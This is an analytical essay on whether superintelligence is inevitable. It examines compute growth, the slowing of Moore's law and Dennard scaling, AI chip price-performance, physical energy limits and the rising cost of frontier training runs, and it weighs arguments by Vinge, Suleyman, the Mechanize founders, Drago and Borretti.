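# Chip chokepoints, slowing hardware progress and the claim that superintelligence is inevitable

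## Why would growth in computing power make superintelligence unstoppable?

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No one has built it yet, but some engineers, executives and writers say someone will, whatever governments, companies or the public decide, because the computing power behind AI grows too fast and spreads too widely for anyone to stop. This inevitability claim is older than today's AI industry. Believing it gives legislators little reason to consider limits on the technology and gives companies a reason to build superintelligence first.

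### Training, running and the chips underneath

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. Developers train it by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting those numbers until its predictions improve. When people then run the model, it uses the finished numbers to turn a question into an answer. Training and running a model both consist of arithmetic on decimal numbers. One such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it used. "Compute" means this computing power, whether counted in operations or in chips.

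In *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and went on to head Microsoft AI, writes that the largest training runs grew a trillion-fold, from about 10¹⁴ FLOP in 2010 to more than 10²⁶ in 2025. Most of this training runs on GPUs, chips first designed for video games that do thousands of simple calculations at once. The H100, a GPU released by the American company Nvidia in 2022, performs about 989 trillion FLOP a second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one H100 about 3,200 years and a hundred thousand of them about twelve days, if they never sat idle. In practice, they do sit idle while waiting for data from memory. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on chip factories, called fabs, to make them, and very few firms own a fab that can.

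Computing power became cheap because of two patterns in chipmaking. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electrical switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. Dennard scaling was the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power, so a chip of a given area runs no hotter with more of them. While both held, each generation of chips had more and faster transistors for the same heat. Dennard scaling broke down around 2005, and Moore's law has since slowed. Neither pattern was a law of nature, and people kept Moore's law going by spending money on it.

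### The argument in four premises

Defenders of the inevitability claim seldom lay it out as an argument. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Compute keeps getting cheaper and more plentiful.
2. Enough compute is sufficient, or nearly so, for superintelligence.
3. So the number of actors able to build superintelligence keeps growing.
4. No one can stop so many actors.

Therefore someone will build it.

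Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for premise 1. It estimates that the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these three factors make "effective compute" grow roughly tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues warn that each factor is uncertain, which makes their product even more uncertain.

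They then exclude growth in investment, because it may not last, and calculate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload still falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and a little under $1,000 in ten. By then, almost anyone could pay for a run like the one that recently produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

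This is the best support for premise 3, but it has a gap. The figures track the cost of a *fixed* task, so they show that today's abilities are becoming cheap. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need. If it needs a fixed number of operations, falling prices will eventually bring it within reach of more and more buyers. But each step up in ability may demand far more compute than the last, a possibility that Genewein and colleagues themselves raise. In that case, the frontier can stay expensive for a long time while less advanced abilities get cheap.

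Premise 2 is harder to pin down. The argument for it is that intelligence is a kind of search through possible models of the world or possible plans, so more compute allows more search and therefore more intelligence. But Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in nearly every real domain, including chess, and that the gains came from searching more cleverly. They also report fairly broad agreement that present methods will not reach human-level AI without additions such as continual learning. They find it hard to dispute, however, that if human-level AI existed, compute alone could be enough to run millions or billions of copies, each many times faster than a person, and it would be odd to deny that the result was superintelligence.

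So more compute may well be enough to get from automated AI research to superintelligence, but not enough to automate AI research in the first place. Reed (2026), however, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even automating AI research would not by itself produce superintelligence in every domain. One reason to doubt that it would is that most skills take practice, and AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most of them.

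### Who has made the argument

The computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the claim its lasting form at a NASA symposium. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) observed that computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades and concluded that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because old ways of predicting the future would fail beyond it, and he thought no prohibition could prevent it, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that even if every government were in deadly fear of it, each advance in automation brought such a large economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

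Fisher and Severini (2025) find in *Making AI Inevitable* that Vinge had already declared the Singularity inevitable in 1983, but appealed to the human desire for competitive advantage only in the 1993 essay. Similar extrapolations go back to the 1900s, when the historian Henry Adams extended the doubling rate of coal extraction to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

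Vinge was more careful than many who followed him, and his 1993 essay describes how he might be wrong. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, hardware might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude, and its growth would level off before anything "woke up". In *Hardware Trends and Software Futures*, a talk to computing professionals, Vinge (2005) told them not to trust any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated". He sketched three futures for Moore's law, treating Premise 1 as only one of them. In the first, growth ends in collapse because civilisation has come to depend on semiconductors as a single point of failure. In the second, growth saturates. In the third, it continues long enough to produce the Singularity, which he still thought the most likely outcome short of disaster.

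The inventor Ray Kurzweil defended exponential growth as a law by arguing that although any single technology grows fast and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, a successor takes over each time, so growth across the whole series stays exponential. On this view, the end of Moore's law would not show that exponential growth was ending. The forecaster Theodore Modis answered that the whole series is itself the middle of one big S-curve. His own record shows how unreliable such fits are. In 2005 he expected internet use to settle at around 72%, and Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92%. They conclude that a curve fitted to all of history tends to assume what it ought to explain, which seems a fair criticism of both Kurzweil and Modis.

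Today's version comes from people who build AI. Suleyman writes that progress in AI will continue if the growth of compute does, and adds, "It will." He expects another thousandfold rise in effective compute by the end of 2028 and wants readers to acquire "a deep intuition for its inevitability". His earlier book, *The Coming Wave*, contains a claim close to premise 3. In a passage quoted in Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman's The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI*, he says that almost every foundational technology follows one "seemingly immutable law", which is that it gets cheaper and easier to use.

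William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, defended premise 4 before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2023. In *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* (2023), he said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone can read the algorithms and send the software around the world at the press of a button. He added that "no nation, and certainly no company, controls a 'chokepoint' to AI development". A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers can perform and that no one can quickly replace. The same testimony dismisses uncontrollable general AI as science fiction, so Dally was not predicting superintelligence. He was also speaking for the company that sells the chips. His evidence that AI has spread was mostly about algorithms and software, which anyone can copy for free, unlike a chip factory.

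Senators talked the same way. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses about fifteen hours of testimony from six hearings of that subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, and lists "AI is inevitable" among three beliefs that witnesses and senators shared. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Richard Blumenthal, the chair, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach interprets this as industry influence, and notes that companies called AI unstoppable while also warning that regulation could stall it. The second observation is stronger than the first. Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have been echoing Dally when he used it. Leach also gives representative quotations rather than counts, so it is unclear how common the belief was.

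*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) finds a similar pattern in two 2024 essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies. Both essays present the arrival of human-level AI as the next step in history. A close reading of two texts cannot show whether readers believed them.

### Incentives, rivalry and the technology tree

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, give the fullest recent defence of premise 4 in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that physics and economics largely fix the order in which humanity discovers technologies. Their conclusion is about AI that replaces all human labour, which is not quite superintelligence, but the same reasoning applies.

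Proponents of the inevitability claim start with simultaneous discovery. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on two continents, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. Their recent example is computing power. Judging by Nvidia's revenue, enough of it to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They also argue that bans fail when a technology has no substitute. Societies gave up much of nuclear power, they say, because coal and gas do the same job, but many countries built nuclear weapons in spite of international efforts to stop them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs abroad, and American controls on encryption collapsed within five years. Proponents concede that human cloning is a real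 exception, but consider it a weak one because its benefits would take decades to show. They conclude that governments can delay but not prevent a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies point by point to the founders of Mechanize. Drago co-founded a company that builds AI to assist workers, so both sides have a commercial interest in the debate. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on toys but never on carts. The Romans had a concrete that later builders lost for nearly two thousand years. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it became competitive. The AI boom grew out of choices that the profit motive didn't dictate, such as Google publishing the design behind today's language models and OpenAI starting as a charity. Drago also points out that the Mechanize founders narrow their claim from technologies in general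 to those that give a decisive advantage. If the only sign of a decisive advantage is that somebody built the technology, no case could count against their claim.

That last objection is strong. The historical examples are weaker, because most of them show that people can change the order and timing of inventions, which Barnett and colleagues partly grant when they allow for delay. Renewables, for instance, were developed alongside fossil fuels, so nobody had to give up anything decisive. Drago lacks a clear case of a technology that offered an immediate, overwhelming military or economic advantage and that every capable state left alone. However, the bans that failed most plainly in the Mechanize essay were on designs and code, so they are a poor guide to whether a ban would work on machines that only a few factories can produce.

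A defender can strengthen the claim by arguing that it requires only two rival governments, not a crowd of builders. Each advance in automation pays for itself, as Vinge saw, so there may be no single moment at which anyone decides whether to build superintelligence. Each government also fears that if it stops, the other will go on. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, opens the *Parting Thoughts* of *Situational Awareness* with the physicist James Chadwick, who realised in the spring of 1941 that an atomic bomb was "not only possible — it was inevitable", because some country would act on ideas that could not stay secret. Very few countries could have built a bomb in 1941, but one of them did within four years.

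Chadwick's example can also be used against the claim of inevitability. He wrote the British report that finally spurred the Manhattan Project, so his belief that the bomb was inevitable helped to bring it about. Fisher and Severini expect that if AI does become inevitable, it will likewise be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Rivalry also describes only how states behave at present, and in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objects that the Mechanize argument leaves out any chance that humanity might get better at acting together. Some who accept that no country can contain AI alone still don't think containment is futile. NDU Press (2025), reviewing *The Coming Wave*, infers that containment has to be international, and Dally told the senators much the same about rules for AI.

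### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Part of the dispute is about the word "inevitable", which can mean that superintelligence will exist at some point, by a given date, or no matter what anyone does.

The open-ended claim that superintelligence will arrive eventually is nearly impossible to refute and almost useless to a government. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, remarks that over the whole future almost anything will happen, including human extinction, and that people go from "eventually" to "so we may as well do it now". People don't reason that way about their own deaths. A fifty-year delay would be consistent with this version of the claim but would matter a great deal to everyone alive.

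Borretti calls the meaning with a date attached "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Forecasts of compute are relevant to this version of the claim, and slower hardware progress can refute it. Even if superintelligence is very likely by a given date, people could still stop it, just as a city council could cancel a half-finished bridge that will very probably open next year.

The inevitability claim depends on the unconditional meaning, the only one that denies that people have a choice. Vinge asserted inevitability in this sense and gave a date. Barnett and colleagues also assert it, though without a date, writing that barriers "will only delay the inevitable". To refute the claim, a critic has to identify a decision that someone could actually take and that would prevent superintelligence, so a forecast of slower growth is not enough.

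A claim of certainty is also hard to justify. Fisher and Severini separate those who hold that AI must transform the world from those, like the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who call it likely provided that current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all four hold at about 66%. That is alarmingly high but far from certain. Some of the doubts that Fisher and Severini report about what machines can do have become less convincing since January 2025, but this point about certainty still holds.

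### Can something inevitable depend on a handful of firms?

Borretti doubts that superintelligence is inevitable mainly because so few companies and countries are developing it. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. By his count, two companies in the same city push the frontier of AI forward. They spend hundreds of billions of dollars, draw on a small pool of researchers who move between laboratories, and have little political power to resist regulation. Only the United States and China are in the race. The spread of nuclear weapons once looked more inevitable, when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them, but none of the three has them now.

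The weak point in Borretti's argument is that it describes how concentrated computing power is in 2026, while premise 3 is about a trend. If the cost of compute falls fourfold each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use, a project that needs $100 billion of compute today would need about $1.5 million of it in eight years. A great many organisations could afford that, so today's concentration may not last. The atomic bomb also shows that concentration alone does not make a technology avoidable.

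There is a partial answer to this. Prices fall because chipmakers keep investing in better chips and laboratories keep testing new methods on large machines. These are largely the same few actors. If governments restrained them, the fall in prices that is supposed to give everyone else their abilities would probably slow as well. In his defence, I would say Borretti has found a period in which a small number of decisions could matter. How long that period lasts depends on hardware and software, and his essay does not settle the question.

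That period might still go unused. Borretti responds to the worry that China would carry on alone by arguing that if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese. This argument works only if both governments come to see it as catastrophic. The Mechanize founders expect full automation to bring cures and abundance, and a state that agreed with them would have no reason to hold back.

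### What the four hardware facts attack

Critics of the inevitability claim usually cite four facts about hardware, and each bears on a different part of the argument.

Transistors no longer improve as they once did, which counts against premise 1, the growth of compute. Suleyman answers that chips are only one source of that growth. Training the language model BERT took 167 minutes on eight Nvidia chips in 2020 and 5.5 minutes on eight newer ones in 2023, a thirtyfold gain over a period in which Moore's law would predict about threefold.

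The cost of frontier training runs, those that produce the most capable models of their time, keeps rising. This counts against premise 3, since fewer actors can pay, and also against premise 1. According to figures from Genewein and colleagues, training compute grows roughly fourfold a year, but cheaper hardware contributes only a factor of 1.5 and increased spending contributes the rest. If spending stopped growing, a millionfold increase in compute would take about 34 years instead of ten. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, expects a slowdown because investors facing bills of hundreds of billions and uncertain returns will scale up in steps, and because larger projects take longer to finish.

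Very few firms can make advanced chips. Dally denied this fact, which is the most direct challenge to premise 4. A government that wanted to stop a thousand builders would not have to find them all if it could control the few suppliers they share. Proposals to halt the production of AI chips are based on this idea.

Governments already restrict chip exports by requiring licences for sales to certain buyers. These controls also bear on premise 4, because they are evidence that states are willing to act. They are weaker evidence that acting works, and controls that one power imposes on another may intensify the rivalry that drives both powers.

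None of the four addresses premise 2, because whether compute suffices for superintelligence depends on AI methods. Better methods also weaken every hardware reply by reducing the compute needed. If methods kept improving threefold a year while hardware stood still, a given result would need about 59,000 times less compute after a decade. It is unknown whether methods could improve that fast without ever-larger machines to experiment on.

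## Has the end of Dennard scaling and the slowing of Moore's law slowed AI chips?

Progress in AI chips has barely slowed, even though transistors improve much more slowly than they did in the 1990s. Critics of the inevitability claim read the transistor slowdown as a sign that growth in computing power is tapering off, but designers have kept AI chips improving by finding other ways to get more arithmetic per dollar and per watt. Premise 1 now depends largely on these methods, some of which are nearly used up.

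### Why smaller transistors used to run no hotter

A transistor uses most of its energy when it switches. It fills with electric charge to turn on and releases the charge to turn off, and the energy ends up as heat. The energy lost each time is proportional to CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge the transistor holds per volt. If it switches f times a second, its switching power is proportional to CV²f.

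Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when an engineer shrinks every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k. Capacitance is proportional to the area of the transistor's gate divided by the thickness of the insulation under it. The area falls by a factor of k² and the thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k. The square of the voltage falls by k². Electrons travel at the same speed but have less far to go, so the switching frequency can rise by k. Each transistor's power is proportional to the product of these three quantities, so it falls by k². Since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the chip gives off as much heat as before while doing k³ times as much switching.

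They checked this by building transistors at two sizes, with k = 5, and the currents and voltages of the small ones closely matched the prediction. They also found that one property did not scale, which was the small current that a transistor leaks when it is switched off. The leak shrinks as the voltage drops further below the threshold at which the transistor turns on, but at room temperature it takes at least 0.06 volts to cut it tenfold, however small the transistor is. Lowering the threshold by 0.18 volts can therefore make the leak a thousand times larger. This hardly mattered in 1974, when thresholds were around 2 volts. By 2005 thresholds could hardly be lowered any further, and a chip had hundreds of millions of transistors leaking current.

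So designers more or less stopped reducing the voltage. The table shows what this does to the sum.

| Quantity | Voltage shrinks by k | Voltage stays fixed | Fixed voltage, k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/k | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Voltage squared | 1/k² | 1 | 1 |
| Switching speed | k | k | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | k² | 2 |
| Heat per unit of area | 1 | k² | 2 |

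A factor of 1.4 was typical for one generation of chips, so heat per unit of area would double each generation. After five generations it would be about thirty times as high, and no one could cool such a chip.

Leakage has since become a much smaller problem. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that 80 billion older, flat transistors would leak about 520 watts, nearly as much as an H100 uses at full load. The same number of modern transistors, whose gates wrap around a raised fin of silicon, would leak about a hundredth of a watt. But the 0.06-volt rule still holds, and chips still run at about 0.7 volts.

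### Chips with more transistors than they can power

Taylor (2012) recalls in *Is Dark Silicon Useful?* that in 2002 IBM, Intel and other processor designers all expected to keep raising clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes each second. Two years later, they found that removing more than about 100 watts of heat from a desktop chip was too expensive. Clock speeds have been nearly flat since.

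Taylor gives the example of a chip with four processors, or cores, running at 1.8 gigahertz. If its transistors are halved in size, sixteen cores fit in the same space, but on the same power the chip can run only four of them at double speed, eight at the old speed, or all sixteen at half speed. Makers of ordinary processors chose something close to eight cores at the old speed. They filled much of the remaining area with memory and other circuits that switch less often. Engineers call the parts of a chip that have to stay off or run slowly "dark silicon".

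*Dark Silicon* (Butler, 2013) describes a test in which the engineers behind GreenDroid, an experimental phone processor, filled a chip with copies of one small circuit and limited it to 3 watts. At the 90-nanometre generation, 5% of the chip could run at full speed, and at 45 nanometres only 1.8% could. They measured a 2.8-fold drop instead of the fourfold drop expected from the table above, because improved materials had made up some of the loss. Butler also describes a forecast from that time that five more generations would make typical programs only 7.9 times faster instead of 32 times.

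AI chips did far better than that. Most programs can't keep hundreds of cores busy, but a neural network repeats the same multiplications and additions billions of times, so thousands of slow units can share the work. An H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz, about the same as the cores in Taylor's example from several generations earlier. Dark silicon also made specialised circuits attractive, because a chip with spare space but no spare power can use the space for circuits that do one job with much less energy. Taylor estimated that such circuits could use ten to a thousand times less energy. Nvidia and Google have built them for the arithmetic of neural networks.

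### What has slowed in Moore's law

Chipmakers give each generation of their manufacturing process, or node, a name such as "3 nm", but the names no longer match any length on the chip. At the 3 nm node, neighbouring gates are about 48 nanometres apart. According to Ho and colleagues, an industry roadmap from 2022 projected that distance to be 38 nanometres in 2037.

New chip nodes now arrive about three years apart. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, began volume production at 3 nm in late 2022 and at 2 nm in the second half of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*. The next full step, called A14, should follow in 2028. Each step also increases density less than it used to. TSMC puts the density of 2 nm at just over 1.15 times that of 3 nm, and expects A14 to fit just over 20% more logic into the same area. Together, these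 two steps multiply density by about 1.4 in five or six years, whereas doubling every two years would have multiplied it by six to eight. A13 follows in 2029 and, according to TSMC (2026), saves a further 6% of area.

The memory cells in processors have almost stopped shrinking. Processors keep the numbers they are working on in SRAM, a fast memory built from the same transistors as the rest of the chip. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the SRAM cell in TSMC's main 3 nm process took up 0.021 square micrometres, the same as at 5 nm. TSMC's own description of its 2 nm process gives that figure again, though Tom's Hardware reported a smaller cell. TSMC still fit about a fifth more memory into each square millimetre at 2 nm, probably by saving space in the circuits around the cells. Designers can also put memory on a separate chip, as the chip company AMD did in 2022 when it bonded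 one on top of a processor (Lapedus, *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*).

The price of a transistor may have stopped falling even earlier. Gordon Moore's original observation was about the number of transistors on a chip at the lowest cost per transistor. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk on how hardware affects AI progress cites a consultancy's estimate that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen to about its 2005 level. This is the most damaging of these figures for premise 1, but it is one firm's estimate, and newer transistors are also faster and use less power.

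Those gains continue. TSMC promises that A14 will be up to 15% faster than 2 nm at the same power, or use up to 30% less power at the same speed. The number of transistors in one package is also still rising. Slides by Fryman (2026), of Intel, show a target of a trillion by 2030. Compared with the 80 billion in an H100, that would be a doubling every 2.2 years, close to the classic pace. But Intel plans to reach the target by joining several chips together, which adds transistors without lowering the cost per transistor.

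### How fast AI chips have improved

The best measure of whether the slowdown in transistors has hurt AI is price-performance, the chip speed that a dollar buys after inflation. Epoch AI adds up the speed of all the AI chips sold in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 and divides it by what buyers paid. It finds that price-performance grew about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which means it doubled every 1.7 years. Genewein and colleagues give about the same rate for the last six decades, so the slowdown does not show up in price-performance.

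"Speed" here means a chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a number with more bits can be more precise. A chip that does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long therefore counts as no faster, because it does more operations only by making each one less precise.

The 49% figure warrants caution because it covers only three years and growth was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the trend depends largely on one change of chip generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. Peak speed also comes from data sheets, and real programs seldom reach it.

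Speed per dollar also grew 49% a year over a longer period, from Nvidia's P100 in 2016 to its GB300 in 2025. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price, adjusted for inflation, but is roughly 200 times as fast by Epoch AI's measure, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much speed.

Chip prices also depend on profit margins. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much speed per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google designs the chip for its own use and pays only what its manufacturing partners charge, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. Stronger competition could therefore lower the price of compute even if chips stopped improving, but only until sellers had no margin left to cut.

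### Where the gains came from

In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2024), compares the company's K20X of 2012 with its B200 of 2024. He finds that a single chip became about 5,000 times faster at running neural networks, counting operations of any precision. He breaks this gain into factors that multiply to 4,800, or about twelve doublings.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
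|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers (from 32 bits to 4) | 32 | 5.0 |
| Instructions that each do more arithmetic | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Smaller transistors (28 nm to 4 nm) | 3 | 1.6 |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 | 1.0 |
| More chip area | 2 | 1.0 |

On this account, smaller transistors supplied fewer than two of the twelve doublings, which probably understates their contribution. The B200 has about thirty times as many transistors as the K20X, and its doubled area explains only a small part of that increase. If transistors hadn't shrunk, there would have been much less room for the specialised circuits in the second row.

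Part of the gain came from using more power. Operations per joule rose 1,250-fold while operations per second rose 5,000-fold, so each chip now draws about four times as much power. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that energy efficiency doubles about every two years. TSMC promises 30% less power every three years, which is an efficiency gain of about 13% a year at best, so most of the improvement has to come from design.

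Shorter numbers helped most because the circuit that multiplies two numbers shrinks roughly with the square of their length. Dally counts a 32-fold gain from cutting the length by a factor of eight, and Epoch AI's measure removes only a factor of eight from that. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, and its length can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then 1, even if researchers find ways to train good models with such crude numbers.

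Bigger instructions have already delivered nearly all the energy savings they can. Before a chip does any arithmetic, it has to fetch and decode an instruction, which takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in Dally's example. A multiply-and-add takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead was 20 times the energy used for the arithmetic. Nvidia's newer instructions multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which has cut the overhead to 16%.

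Chip area has also reached a limit, because a lithography machine can print only so large a pattern in one exposure. The B200 already joins two chips of the maximum size. Nvidia can join more, but each additional chip costs money and needs power, so this raises speed per package much more than speed per dollar. Power per package can also keep rising for as long as engineers can remove the heat and customers will pay for the electricity.

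Dally expects another tenfold gain in efficiency from skipping more zeros, using better number formats and moving data less. That would sustain growth of 40% a year for about seven years. He also expects a gain of ten to a hundred times from more efficient models, but that is progress in software.

### Is a limit close?

The Asterisk essay argues that chip progress is slowing. It cites a 2015 estimate that silicon gates shorter than 4 or 5 nanometres would switch at random because of heat, a length it expected the industry to reach by 2030. It also quotes a prediction that lithography will reach its resolution limit around 2029. Its most pessimistic argument is about memory. Over twenty years, processor speed had risen 90,000-fold, but the rate at which processors could read from main memory had risen only thirtyfold. The essay calculated that the compute used in training runs could grow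 no more than threefold by 2030 without the runs spending more and more time waiting for memory.

That forecast has already failed. The largest training runs passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. The essay extrapolated from ordinary memory, which had improved by less than 20% a year. AI companies instead paid for high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. The B200 reads 8 terabytes a second from this memory, compared with about 3.35 for the H100 two years earlier. Each chip added to a training run also has its own memory.

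The underlying complaint is still fair, though. Between the second and seventh generations of Google's AI chips, arithmetic became fifty times faster and access to memory only about twelve times. Specialisation also gives a huge gain only once, when a designer moves a job from a general processor to a circuit made for it, because the next such circuit has to improve on one that is already good.

Forecasts based on transistors alone have tended to miss such gains. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimated that GPUs would reach a limit of between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations a second on 32-bit numbers, once transistors can shrink no further. The H100 is not far below that range on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. But AI developers had largely stopped using 32-bit numbers by then, and the H100 does nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

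People who expect progress to continue can point to decades of premature announcements that Moore's law was over, and to how much room is left. On average, each transistor on an H100 takes up a square about 100 nanometres wide, nearly 200 times the width of the repeating unit in a silicon crystal. Chips are also still mostly flat, though makers of flash memory already stack well over a hundred layers of cells.

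I find the argument that physics leaves room for improvement less convincing than the record of past gains. Physics left room for much smaller SRAM cells at 3 nm, but according to figures in Tom's Hardware, the cells in TSMC's first 3 nm process were only about 5% smaller than at 5 nm, and those in its main 3 nm process were the same size as at 5 nm. New kinds of memory have mostly disappointed, including 3D XPoint, which Intel abandoned in 2022. Stacking works well for flash because only a few cells are active at a time, but ten stacked layers all doing arithmetic give off ten times the heat of one layer through the same surface, which is the problem that ended Dennard scaling.

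A slowdown would not affect everyone equally. In Penn Engineering's *In Question*, the computer engineer André DeHon argues that without regular shrinking of transistors, advanced computing would be expensive and would "cease to trickle down" to ordinary people. That would count against premise 3 more than premise 1, because the richest companies could still buy more chips after everyone else had stopped.

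### The least energy an operation can use

Physics sets a minimum on the energy of computing. In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant (not the shrinking factor above), which converts temperature into energy. Before the erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0. The disorder the bit loses must leave as heat. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

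Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum needed to erase a bit of information. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, assumes that one operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. At the limit, a chip could then perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, roughly three million times as many as the 10¹³ or so that today's chips manage.

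Ordinary transistors will stop becoming more efficient long before they reach the Landauer limit. To hold a bit reliably, a transistor needs ten to a hundred times the Landauer energy, or stray heat will flip the bit. Ho and colleagues estimate that each operation also switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. Wires use even more energy. Sending a bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule), four times as much as a 16-bit operation, and fetching a bit from main memory takes about 5,000. The energy needed to charge a given length of wire has barely changed in fifteen years, because making wires thinner doesn't reduce their capacitance much.

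Ho and colleagues combined the plausible ranges for all these quantities in a simulation. Their central estimate is that CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's chips, can become about 200 times more efficient than the H100. That estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five either way, so the true figure could easily be 40 or 1,000. If efficiency keeps rising 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the low estimate around 2033, the central one around 2038 and the high one around 2043.

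Sandia National Laboratories (2023), a US government research centre, gives a much lower figure, about ten times. That figure refers to the energy of the basic devices, while Ho and colleagues also allow for designs that switch fewer transistors per operation, so the two estimates are closer than they look. The Sandia researchers also work on the main alternative, reversible computing, in which circuits recover most of their energy instead of turning it into heat. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a machine that never erased any could in principle go below it. No one has built a reversible chip that competes with ordinary ones. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible, optical and analogue computing from their estimate.

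The energy limit also limits how cheap compute can get. In 2023, an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years took about $3,000 of electricity. If chips became free but efficiency didn't improve, compute would get only about eleven times cheaper. If efficiency also improved by the full 200-fold, compute would get about 2,300 times cheaper, which would take about nineteen years at 49% a year. Since chips will never be free, CMOS will probably stop getting cheaper at this rate before the early 2040s unless electricity becomes much cheaper. After that, ten times as much compute would cost about ten times as much.

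## Can spending on frontier training keep rising?

Most of the growth in training compute came from developers spending more, and about a quarter came from better chips. Spending can't grow at the recent rate for long. If it did, a single training run would cost 1% of world output by around the end of 2032. So either growth in compute slows within a few years, or AI first makes the world economy grow much faster.

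### How much of the growth developers bought

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the compute that each dollar buys. The growth rates therefore multiply too:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, reports that the cost of frontier training grows 3.5-fold a year and the price-performance of chips 1.49-fold. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's direct estimate, for frontier language models since 2020, is about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six. Spending supplied just over three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale, which is the usual way to divide up a product.

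The match is partly luck. The price-performance figure covers only the years since 2023, and it understates the growth in FLOP per dollar because it leaves out gains from number formats with fewer bits.

A developer can spend more on a run by using more chips or using them for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. That implies the value of the chips used in a run has grown about 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4 × 1.4 × 1.49 is 5.0. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute to longer runs, though a factor of 1.4 is closer to a fifth on a logarithmic scale.

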